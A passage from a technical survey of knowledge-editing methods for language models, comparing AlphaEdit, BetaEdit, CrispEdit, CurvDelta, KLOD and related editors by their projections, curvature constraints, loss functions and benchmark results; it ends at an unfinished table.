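- **Phi-3** scored 48.85 on CounterFact after editing and zero on ZsRE. The researchers suspect that the code selects the wrong vectors, because Phi-3 merges several matrices that other models keep separate. But the unedited model had already scored 46.35 on CounterFact, where other models score between 8 and 22, so the test may not suit Phi-3 in the first place.
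- **Gemma 2** reached only 45.25 on CounterFact and 0.43 on ZsRE. It rescales the output of each feed-forward block, which may distort the change that the editor is trying to make. This could explain why new facts failed to take hold. It explains the loss of old ones less well, since an unchanged output stays unchanged after rescaling.

One discrepancy remained even at 2,000 edits. The edited models wrote incoherent text, and their consistency with reference articles was far below the published scores. This was partly because the text-generation function mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing it with a standard function brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The researchers could not tell whether the code or the editing caused this. *EvoEdit* reports a consistency score of 32.92 for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.2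 3B, compared with 1.77 in the reproducibility study, which suggests that the code was the cause.

### Leakage through directions that are not quite free

A projection that really left stored facts untouched should not wear out after 5,000 edits. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, trace the problem to the cut-off for eigenvalues. The preserved keys still make some use of the directions below it, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved values. Liu and colleagues call this leakage and measure it as

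$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F$$

where $V_0 = W K_0$ holds the original values and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With an exact null space, it would stay at zero. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, it grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's.

An editor designed to prevent damage can do more of it than MEMIT because it has dropped the preservation term. In terms of the eigenvectors, the squared leakage is

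$$\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\|\Delta u_j\|^2$$

MEMIT's objective includes this sum, so it penalizes changes in every direction in proportion to how much the direction is used. AlphaEdit forbids changes in directions with eigenvalues above the cut-off and treats all directions below it alike. It makes no distinction between eigenvalues of 0.009 and 0.000009, although the same change produces a thousand times as much squared leakage in the first direction as in the second. Leakage can also accumulate over successive edits. If 100 equal updates change the weights in the same direction, the total leakage is 100 times that of one update.

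BetaEdit makes two changes. It restores the penalty for disturbing preserved keys, and it extends the projection to the keys of past edits. With $K_t$ and $R_t$ for the keys and required changes of the current edit, the update is

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^{\top}P_t\,\big(\lambda_2I + (K_tK_t^{\top} + C^{(t)})P_t\big)^{-1}, \qquad C^{(t)} = \lambda_1K_0K_0^{\top} + \sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^{\top}$$

The projection $P_t$ keeps only directions that $C^{(t)}$ hardly uses. Recomputing it is expensive, so BetaEdit does this only about once every 1,000 edits.

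Liu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact, making one edit at a time, which is harder than editing in batches. They also gave MEMIT a term for past edits. They counted an edit as a success only if the new answer ranked first, so a broken model scores about 0 here instead of 50.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
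| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit was the only one of the three still working on all the models after 10,000 edits. It preserved general capability better than locality. Between 300 and 10,000 edits, Llama 3's MMLU score fell only from 60.1 to 57.4, but its locality fell from 19.0 to 10.2. (The unedited model scored about 22, because this test requires the dataset's own answer to rank first.)

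The trade-off that AlphaEdit was meant to remove also returns. When Liu and colleagues set the preservation weight $\lambda_1$ to 0 or 10, Llama 3 collapsed within 5,000 edits. When they set $\lambda_1$ to 10,000, locality was high but the editor installed fewer facts.

### Projecting past edits and penalising changes to older knowledge

Protecting past edits also helps preserve the model's general abilities. Without the term that protects them, BetaEdit's edit success on Llama 3 fell to zero and its MMLU score to 10 by 2,000 edits, compared with 95.6 and 59.8 with the term. Liu and colleagues prove that such a term makes the total weight change smaller, provided that the updates do not oppose one another.

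A generally stronger penalty did not have the same benefit. Liu and colleagues doubled MEMIT's preservation weight and, separately, replaced the keys of past edits with random ones. Both changes reduced the growth of the weights somewhat, but also reduced edit success.

AlphaEdit penalises changes to past edits, but a penalty still allows later edits to override them. *EvoEdit* measures this effect on Llama 3 with edits made one at a time. Between the 100th and the 2,000th edit, accuracy on the first 100 facts fell by 53 per cent with AlphaEdit and by 2 per cent with EvoEdit. EvoEdit's drop was smaller because it removes each edit's directions from $P$ before making the next. After 10,000 edits made in batches, its edit success was still 98.29.

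The projection must hold when updates are merged, as well as over time. Sugawara and Okada used a standard rule to merge AlphaEdit updates from ten simulated institutions. About 14 per cent of the merged update lay outside the permitted directions, and edit success fell from 97.08 to 79.69. A rule that took the projection into account raised edit success to 94.67.

An editor thus has to protect both what the model learned in training and what earlier edits installed, and it can use a projection or a penalty for each. *ManiEdit*, from September 2026, compares all four pairings. It makes 500 edits, one at a time, and the new facts are passages of text instead of single words. It scores the answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a text's meaning is to a reference. The table shows results on UnKEBench, a collection of deliberately false passages.

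| Knowledge from training | Past edits | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Projection | 43.69 | 8.17 |
| Penalty | Penalty | 46.73 | 3.95 |
| Projection | Penalty | 37.08 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | Projection | 76.63 | 76.22 |

AlphaEdit's arrangement, in the third row, did worst on both models. The reverse arrangement, which ManiEdit uses, did best by a wide margin. It also came first on two other collections when tested with the questions used for editing. With reworded questions, its lead was sometimes negligible (in one case, 50.78 against 50.33 for the arrangement with two penalties). The comparison is not perfectly matched because the third-row version lacks AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update.

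The likely reason for the difference is how much space each kind of knowledge occupies. Knowledge from training uses nearly every direction to some degree, so a projection has to forbid many useful directions outright and leave the rest unprotected. A penalty can charge for each according to its use:

$$\min_{\Delta_t}\;\|(W_{t-1}+\Delta_tP_{t-1})K_t - V_t\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta_t\Sigma^{1/2}\|^2$$

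Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the text sample, so the second term is MEMIT's preservation penalty. $P_{t-1}$ excludes only the keys of past edits.

Results in *BetaEdit* fit this explanation. On Llama 3, a version that restored the preservation penalty but never refreshed the projection collapsed within 5,000 edits, whereas MEMIT, which has penalties but no projection, still had an edit success of 87.1. When Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT a projection that covered past edits, it kept working through 10,000 edits.

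Past edits use far fewer directions. In ManiEdit's test on Qwen2.5, the 500 passages produced 1,427 keys, each with 18,944 entries, so excluding these keys removed at most 7.5 per cent of the directions. Even this protection is approximate, because ManiEdit adds $\Delta_t$ to the weights without multiplying it by $P_{t-1}$ again. In the median case, the projection reduced a new edit's effect on earlier keys about thirtyfold.

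ManiEdit would also run out of directions eventually, possibly after about 6,600 passages at the same rate. Its longest test stopped at 1,000.

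## CrispEdit: making general capability an explicit constraint

AlphaEdit protects the output of individual matrices, but users care about what the whole model writes. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the model's predictions instead. It allows an edit to change a matrix's output for preserved keys, provided that the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text barely changes.

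### A limit instead of a penalty

The sample, called the reference dataset, serves as the preservation set. The capability loss $L_{\text{cap}}(\theta)$ is the model's average prediction loss on it. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(L_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\, L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

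where $d$ measures how far the capability loss has moved and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

Ikram and colleagues give two reasons for not using a weighted penalty. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, and the editor would have to keep computing the penalty on a reference dataset that is usually much larger than the set of edits. A constraint can instead become a rule about permitted update directions, which the editor computes once and reuses for later edits. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), whose later method *CurvDelta* builds on the same idea, also object that choosing $\lambda$ does not fix in advance how much damage an edit will do.

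### Steep and flat directions

The editor approximates the capability loss near the original weights. Suppose for now that those weights minimise it, so that its gradient there is zero. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the Taylor expansion then gives

$$L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0+\Delta) - L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describe its curvature. A step of length $s$ along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\sigma_j$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sigma_j s^2$. In trained networks, a few directions are typically steep and most are nearly flat, so an editor can change the weights a good deal along the flat directions without raising the loss much.

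Suppose a model has two weights, and changing them by $x$ and $y$ raises its capability loss by $\tfrac12(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$. The edit works if $x + y = 1$.

| Update | $x$ | $y$ | Rise in capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.126 |
| Flat direction only | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Least harmful update | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 0.00495 |

Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights equally and does 25 times as much damage as an update in the flat direction. The update in the flat direction is almost as good as the best possible update.

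To choose the permitted directions, CrispEdit sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and blocks the fewest leading directions that account for a fraction $\gamma$ of the total curvature. If $U_{>k}$ holds the remaining eigenvectors, the editor projects the gradient of the editing loss at each step:

$$g^{\text{proj}} = P_\gamma\,\nabla L_{\text{edit}}(\theta), \qquad P_\gamma = U_{>k}U_{>k}^{\top}$$

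The rest is ordinary fine-tuning. In the example, the steep direction accounts for 99 per cent of the curvature, so $\gamma = 0.9$ blocks only that direction and leaves the flat one available for the edit. Setting $\gamma = 0.995$ blocks both directions, so no edit is possible.

Setting $\gamma$ is not the same as setting $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the flat update in the table is acceptable, but the projector would also allow an update twice as long, which would raise the loss by 0.02. It would block a move of 0.1 in the steep direction, even though that would raise the loss by only 0.005. In practice the user picks $\gamma$ and measures the damage afterwards, much as with $\lambda$.

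### Models that have not finished training

The original weights rarely minimise the capability loss exactly. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the reference dataset only stands in for the training data. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure the change with a Bregman divergence, the height of a curve above its tangent. For a model output $f_\theta$, a reference answer $y$ and a loss $\ell$, it is

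$$\ell(f_\theta, y) - \ell(f_{\theta_0}, y) - \big\langle \nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0}, y),\; f_\theta - f_{\theta_0}\big\rangle$$

Suppose the loss is $u^2$ and the original output is $u = 3$. The divergence is $u^2 - 9 - 6(u-3) = (u-3)^2$. Moving to 2 would lower the loss itself, but the divergence counts a move to 2 or to 4 as the same departure. Because it is always zero and flat at the original output, its quadratic approximation has no first-order term, whether or not training had finished:

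$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}G\,\Delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}H_{\text{out}}J\big]$$

Here $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights, and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian.

For a language model's usual loss, this divergence equals the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions. The part of the loss that contains $y$ is linear in the outputs, so it cancels out of the divergence. The constraint therefore preserves the model's predictions on the reference text, including its mistakes, but does not directly preserve its test scores.

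### Making the curvature affordable

In Llama 3 8B, each matrix that CrispEdit edits has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million weights. The matrix $G$ for these weights would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. Ikram and colleagues use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

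The vector $a$ is the key that enters the matrix, and $g$ measures how the model's log-probabilities change with the matrix's output. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Together, the two factors have about 222 million entries. The approximation treats $a$ and $g$ as statistically independent.

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are products of the factors' eigenvalues. The curvature for each pair of input and output directions is therefore how much ordinary text uses the input direction, multiplied by how sensitive the predictions are to the output direction. CrispEdit rewrites the gradient in terms of these pairs, sets the high-curvature components to zero and converts the result back, without building the full projector. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use $A$, but not $S$.

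### Stricter in theory, looser in practice

Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit, with an exact null space, is a restrictive special case of their method. Their Proposition 1 says that for changes to one layer, using the same reference examples,

$$\text{Null}(K_{\text{cap}}) \subseteq \text{Null}(G_{\text{cap}})$$

where $K_{\text{cap}}$ represents the layer's inputs on those examples. The proof is short. If a change leaves the layer's output the same for every reference input, later layers receive the same vectors and the predictions cannot move, so $J_i\Delta = 0$ for every example $i$. It follows that

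$$\Delta^{\top}G\Delta = \sum_i (J_i\Delta)^{\top}H_i\,(J_i\Delta) = 0$$

where $H_i$ is the output curvature for example $i$. Since $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, $G\Delta = 0$. The converse fails because later layers may ignore some changes to the output.

This suggests that AlphaEdit is too restrictive, although the leakage described earlier suggests the opposite. The proposition concerns an exact null space, which would leave little or no room for edits. In practice, AlphaEdit uses a wider, approximate null space that lets damage through. *FisherEdit* reports that AlphaEdit's default cut-off blocks only a few dozen directions in a layer of Llama 3. Switching off the projection hardly changed edit success, generality or locality over most of the range tested, whereas changing the penalty on update size had a large effect. A stricter cut-off improved locality but sharply reduced edit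 success and generality.

When both editors use approximate null spaces, each may permit directions that the other blocks. In this invented example, AlphaEdit blocks directions with input eigenvalues above 1, and CrispEdit uses $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Input eigenvalue | Output eigenvalue | Curvature | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | blocked | blocked |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | blocked | permitted |
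| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | permitted | blocked |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | permitted | permitted |

AlphaEdit misses an opportunity to edit in the second row, where changing the output barely affects the predictions. In the third row, text seldom uses the input, but changing the output does considerable harm.

### From an image classifier to Llama 3

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute the true Hessian. They trained it to 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), then fine-tuned it to recognise clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with different values of $\gamma$. Projection with the Hessian gave the best compromise between the two tasks. The Gauss–Newton version came close, and K-FAC did reasonably well. Adam-NSCL, which like AlphaEdit uses only a layer's inputs, did worse. The researchers recomputed the projector whenever the weights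 had changed by more than 25 per cent. The batch version of CrispEdit for language models does not do this.

They then made 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia text as the reference dataset. The edited model generated its answers freely, and a second model judged them, as in Yang and colleagues' realistic test. The table shows edit success and generality for prompts that asked the model to answer the question. LocBF-FT fine-tunes a single, carefully chosen layer.

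| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 / 43.1 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 23.3 / 23.2 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 / 59.7 | 61.1 / 41.6 | 50.4 / 46.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 60.6 | 74.9 / 57.0 | 72.9 / 66.8 |
| CrispEdit, batch | 80.5 / 69.0 | 79.4 / 55.9 | 77.0 / 70.2 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 / 62.9 | 66.5 / 43.8 | 66.7 / 59.8 |

The sequential version makes 100 edits at a time. After each group, it computes K-FAC factors for the new edits and adds them to running averages, so later updates avoid directions that matter to earlier facts. It doesn't need to store the edits themselves.

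Batch CrispEdit had the highest edit success on all three datasets, but its lead depended on the prompt. When the model received only the question, AlphaEdit had higher edit success than CrispEdit on WikiBigEdit (73.9 against 28.4 per cent) and CounterFact (50.5 against 38.4), while CrispEdit still led on ZsRE (57.4 against 48.1).

CrispEdit took about 4 minutes to make the ZsRE edits, while AlphaEdit took over 7 hours. After a longer run of 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit's success rate with the question-answering prompt was 77.4 per cent, while AlphaEdit's had fallen to 0.3 per cent.

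### The claim of less than 1 per cent degradation

Ikram and colleagues say that CrispEdit degrades capabilities by less than 1 per cent on average across datasets. They measured capabilities with MMLU, IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K. The table gives Llama 3's scores on these tests, with their mean added.

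| Edits | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| ZsRE, batch | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 63.8 |
| CounterFact, batch | 69.3 | 67.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 63.4 |
| WikiBigEdit, batch | 69.3 | 70.5 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| ZsRE, sequential | 67.8 | 70.2 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| CounterFact, sequential | 67.9 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 |
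| WikiBigEdit, sequential | 69.2 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 62.9 |

The claim holds for batch editing of Llama 3. CrispEdit lowered the mean score by 0.1 to 0.8 points, an average loss of about 0.7 per cent of the original score, while AlphaEdit lowered it to between 40.0 and 55.8.

Averaging also lets gains cancel losses. ARC fell by 3 or 4 points after every batch, while GSM8K rose by up to 3. With only 200 questions per test, a score near 58 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these changes could be due to chance. Tests of this size are enough to rule out a collapse, but not to show that the true loss is under 1 per cent.

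The claim does not hold for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the other model tested. Edit success and generality here are for questions with the question-answering prompt.

| Edits | Success | Generality | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.9 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 54.2 |
| ZsRE, batch | 77.8 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 32.8 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 58.5 | 47.5 |
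| CounterFact, batch | 63.3 | 34.4 | 61.5 | 40.5 | 47.3 | 44.0 | 58.5 | 50.4 |
| WikiBigEdit, batch | 62.9 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 50.2 |
| ZsRE, sequential | 55.5 | 40.7 | 59.3 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 49.2 |
| CounterFact, sequential | 64.6 | 41.8 | 58.4 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 49.4 |
| WikiBigEdit, sequential | 53.4 | 43.3 | 59.9 | 34.0 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

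CrispEdit's mean capability score fell by 4 to 7 points, or 7 to 12 per cent, and instruction-following dropped most. CrispEdit did far better than AlphaEdit, whose mean after the ZsRE edits was 21.1. But it did not dominate LocBF-FT, which reached an edit success of 76.8 on WikiBigEdit with a mean capability score of 48.6.

### How much depends on the settings

The choice of $\gamma$ affected edit success more than capability. On ZsRE, Llama 3's edit success was 80.5 with $\gamma = 0.7$, 71.2 with 0.9 and 37.8 with 0.99, while its GSM8K score stayed between 73 and 76. On CounterFact, 0.9 worked best. At 0.5, edit success fell to 45.5 and GSM8K to 43.5, so making edits succeed and preserving capability don't always conflict. Edit success probably fell because a damaged model has difficulty writing a clean answer even when it has learned the new fact.

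Ikram and colleagues chose $\gamma$ separately for each dataset but ran the other editors with their published settings. If they had used 0.9 for ZsRE as well, CrispEdit's edit success would have been about one point higher than AlphaEdit's and its generality nearly three points lower, but it would have kept its large advantage in general capability.

The reference dataset could be small. In a test on ZsRE with $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 Wikipedia passages were enough for an edit success of 74.2 and a GSM8K score of 75.0. With 10 passages, these scores fell to 53.6 and 57.5, and without projection they were 46.8 and 50.0. Broad skills probably depend on directions that almost any text uses, so a small sample is enough to identify them. But a hundred passages can't cover the individual facts that an edit might disturb.

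### Why locality still falls

CrispEdit protected neighbouring facts less well than AlphaEdit. In a separate test with teacher forcing, Llama 3's locality on CounterFact fell from 89.4 to 55.2 with batch CrispEdit and to 69.1 with AlphaEdit, although CrispEdit installed more of the new facts (99.8 per cent against 94.3). The two editors scored almost the same on ZsRE's mostly unrelated questions.

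Averaging the curvature over the reference dataset may explain the difference. If only one text in 10,000 depends on a direction, averaging divides that text's contribution to the curvature by 10,000, and the direction looks flat. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that steep directions tied to single examples largely cancel out in the average. Removing a model's low-curvature components while keeping the high-curvature ones preserved its general abilities and mainly suppressed its recitation of memorised text. If facts about the Louvre are stored like memorised text, many of them lie in the low-curvature directions that CrispEdit edits.

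A sharp cut-off may add to the problem. *FisherEdit* objects that it can remove directions the edit needs while leaving the others unprotected. Its own penalty on changes to sensitive weights comes from the same quadratic approximation:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the estimated sensitivity for one weight. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, locality was 75.7 with this penalty and 72.2 with one that treated all weights alike. CrispEdit was not among the editors in that comparison, so it remains unclear which approach preserves neighbouring facts better.

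### CurvDelta: constraining the finished update

CrispEdit projects the gradient and then passes it to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's step based on the size of its recent gradients. Xiao and colleagues point out that this rescaling can move the update out of the permitted directions. Suppose the only permitted direction is $(3, 1)$ and the projected gradient points along it. Adam's first step changes both weights by nearly the same amount, so it points roughly along $(1, 1)$ and moves about half as far in the blocked direction as in the permitted one.

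CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the weight change itself. With $\delta$ for the matrix that the optimiser adjusts, the model receives

$$\Delta W = P^{\text{out}}\,\delta\,P^{\text{in}}$$

The two projectors remove the steep output directions and the heavily used input directions separately. In the earlier four-row example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ for each factor, this permits only the last row. The rule is stricter than CrispEdit's but needs less memory. It also works with LoRA's small added matrices, in a version called CurvLoRA.

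Xiao and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage, which they measure as KL divergence on the preservation set:

$$\tfrac12\sum_l \kappa_l\,\|\Delta W_l\|_F^2$$

where $\kappa_l$ is the highest curvature still permitted in layer $l$. The formula accounts for the length of the update, which $\gamma$ alone does not. But it assumes that the quadratic and K-FAC approximations are accurate, and over a full training run they were not. In tests of CurvLoRA, the measured divergence was always at least 2,400 times the supposed limit. Both figures rose and fell together as the settings changed, so the formula can help to compare settings but can't guarantee a tolerance.

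Those tests used unlearning, in which a model must forget some facts about invented authors and keep others. On Llama 3.2 3B, the divergence on the facts to keep was 0.62 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.75 after CrispEdit and 0.15 after CurvDelta. With the same permitted directions, projecting the update instead of the gradient raised the score for retained abilities only from 65.1 to 65.6. CrispEdit scored 61.5, so most of CurvDelta's advantage on that score probably came from its choice of directions or other settings.

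CurvDelta has no published results on fact editing, but Xiao and colleagues tested whether models could learn maths or programming without losing general knowledge. The table gives average scores for Llama 2 7B. Replay mixes samples from the preservation set into the training data, which in effect minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

| Method | Maths | Knowledge kept | Programming | Knowledge kept |
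|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0 | 45.6 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.4 |

On Llama 2, CurvDelta did best on both measures in programming, but replay beat it on both in maths. Replay was less reliable on a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, where maths training with replay cut the knowledge score from 24.2 to 14.4, while training with CurvDelta cut it to 22.9. A curvature constraint can therefore preserve a model's knowledge in cases where replay, a simple mixture of losses, fails to.

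## KLOD: raising the new answer only as far as needed

CrispEdit restricts the directions in which fine-tuning may change the weights but keeps the usual loss for the new fact. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, August 2026) changes that loss instead. It raises the new answer's probability to a chosen level and penalises other changes in the model's predictions. KLOD builds on LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method called LocBF-FT in the CrispEdit comparison.

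### Fine-tuning as an editor

Editing papers usually include fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that these papers tested it badly. The usual code trains on one fact until the model has memorised it, then moves to the next without returning to earlier facts. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it goes through the whole set of facts several times in shuffled order and computes each update from a batch of them.

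With 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, switching FT-M from depth-first to breadth-first training raised its edit success from 75.3 to 99.7 and its generality from 67.2 to 91.8, while still using one fact per update. Under depth-first training, later edits had overwritten earlier ones, so by the end success was 51 per cent on the first 200 facts and 96 per cent on the last 200. Using larger batches with breadth-first training preserved more of the model's general capability.

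Yang and colleagues also tried 160 places to edit in Llama 3. Nearly all gave near-perfect edit success, so they chose mainly by the edited model's general capability. They selected the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22 in Llama 3 and of layer 6 in Qwen2.5 7B. LocFT-BF combines this choice of matrix with breadth-first training in batches.

After 3,000 edits, LocFT-BF's success rate in free generation was above 98 per cent on all three models and all three test sets, and Llama 3's general capability score was within 0.4 points of its original 57.26. The method also made 100,000 ZsRE edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights, at a success rate of 99.8 per cent. The training answers ended with an end-of-text marker, which trained the models to stop and so avoided the rambling seen in earlier tests.

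The high success rates depend on the set-up. When Ikram and colleagues ran LocFT-BF on Llama 3 and gave the model only the question, success was 25.2 per cent on ZsRE and 10.9 per cent on CounterFact. Breadth-first training also needs all the facts at once, so a user whose facts arrive one by one has to keep the old ones and retrain on them.

A more serious gap is that Yang and colleagues did not measure locality. They measured general capability instead, which they considered a more rigorous check. Jeong and colleagues measured LocFT-BF's locality after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 and got 1.87.

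### Why cross-entropy disturbs other answers

LocFT-BF minimises cross-entropy, the standard training loss. The model gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For the new answer's token $a$, the loss is

$$-\log p_a = -z_a + \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The loss falls when $z_a$ rises, but also when the other logits fall. Its derivative with respect to the logits is $p_a - 1$ for the new token and $p_v$ for every other token, so a gradient step on the logits lowers those of the most likely alternatives the most. This changes the alternatives' probabilities relative to one another, which the edit doesn't require. The loss also keeps falling until $p_a$ reaches 1, so training continues to make the model more certain long after "Rome" has become its top answer.

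Other editors also make the new answer too certain. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned before editing, 0.99 to facts installed by EMMET and 0.75 to facts installed by AlphaEdit. They changed the editors to stop optimising the target value once the new answer was the most likely token in every training context. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, this raised AlphaEdit's edit success from 72.7 to 88.4, its generality from 63.4 to 82.1 and its locality from 52.9 to 56.5.

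A model that is too certain of the new answer can also give it to other questions. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J on multi-step questions for which the new answer was usually wrong. After ROME edits, the model gave that answer an average probability of 41 per cent.

Some tokens need much less training than others. Once a model has written "Donald", for example, it hardly needs to learn "Trump". To account for this, OVERTONE (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*) trains each token towards a mixture of the new answer and the model's own predictions, and stops when the two are close. But it takes those predictions from the model during editing, so they can drift as the model changes. This may be why OVERTONE's locality was only 1.83 in the same test as LocFT-BF.

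### The three parts of the loss

KLOD compares the edited model with the original and treats the new answer separately from everything else. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct next token at a position where the model should produce part of the new answer. The term that installs the fact is

$$L_{\text{odds}} = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

This hinge loss falls as $p$ rises and is zero once $p$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$, which is 0.85 in the main experiments.

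The next term covers the other tokens at the same position. Remove the new token and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With $q_0$ for the result in the original model and $q$ for the result in the edited one, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{nt}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

The last term applies to earlier positions, such as the one where the model predicts "Tower" after "The Eiffel". No prediction there needs to change, so the penalty covers the full distribution:

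$$L_{\text{prefix}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_f \,\|\, P_{f^*})$$

KLOD averages each term over its positions and minimises

$$L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}$$

KLOD edits the same matrices as LocFT-BF and also trains breadth-first. Unlike AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, it uses no Wikipedia text. Its preservation set is the model's original predictions on the edit prompts and answers.

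### An example with four words

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words. The table shows their probabilities after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Updates A, B and C are possible results of an edit.

| Update | Rome | Paris | London | Berlin | Cross-entropy | $L_{\text{odds}}$ | $L_{\text{nt}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 3.93 | 0 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
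| B | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.46 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Update A shrinks the probabilities of the three alternatives by the same factor, while B also makes London more likely than Paris. Cross-entropy is the same for A and B and lowest for C. KLOD's loss at this position is $0.6 \times 1.46 = 0.87$ for B and zero for both A and C, so moving from A to C would not reduce it.

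An ordinary KL penalty on all four words would be 1.40 for update A, because it would also penalize the intended rise of "Rome". Leaving the new token out of the penalty avoids this.

For the prefix term, suppose the edit also makes "Rome" more likely at an earlier position, changing the four probabilities there from $(0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$. The divergence is 0.25, which adds 0.30 to the loss.

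The penalties have to keep the alternatives in proportion, because the hinge only limits how long training pushes them down. Before the edit, the hinge's derivatives for the four logits are $(-1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, and those of cross-entropy are $(-0.9, 0.72, 0.09, 0.09)$. Both losses push Paris down eight times as hard as London.

### Results after 3,000 edits

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits from each dataset to the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Locality here means unchanged output, and general capability is the average score on five tests of maths, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment analysis and translation.

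| Model and test set | Editor | Edit success | Generality | Locality | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
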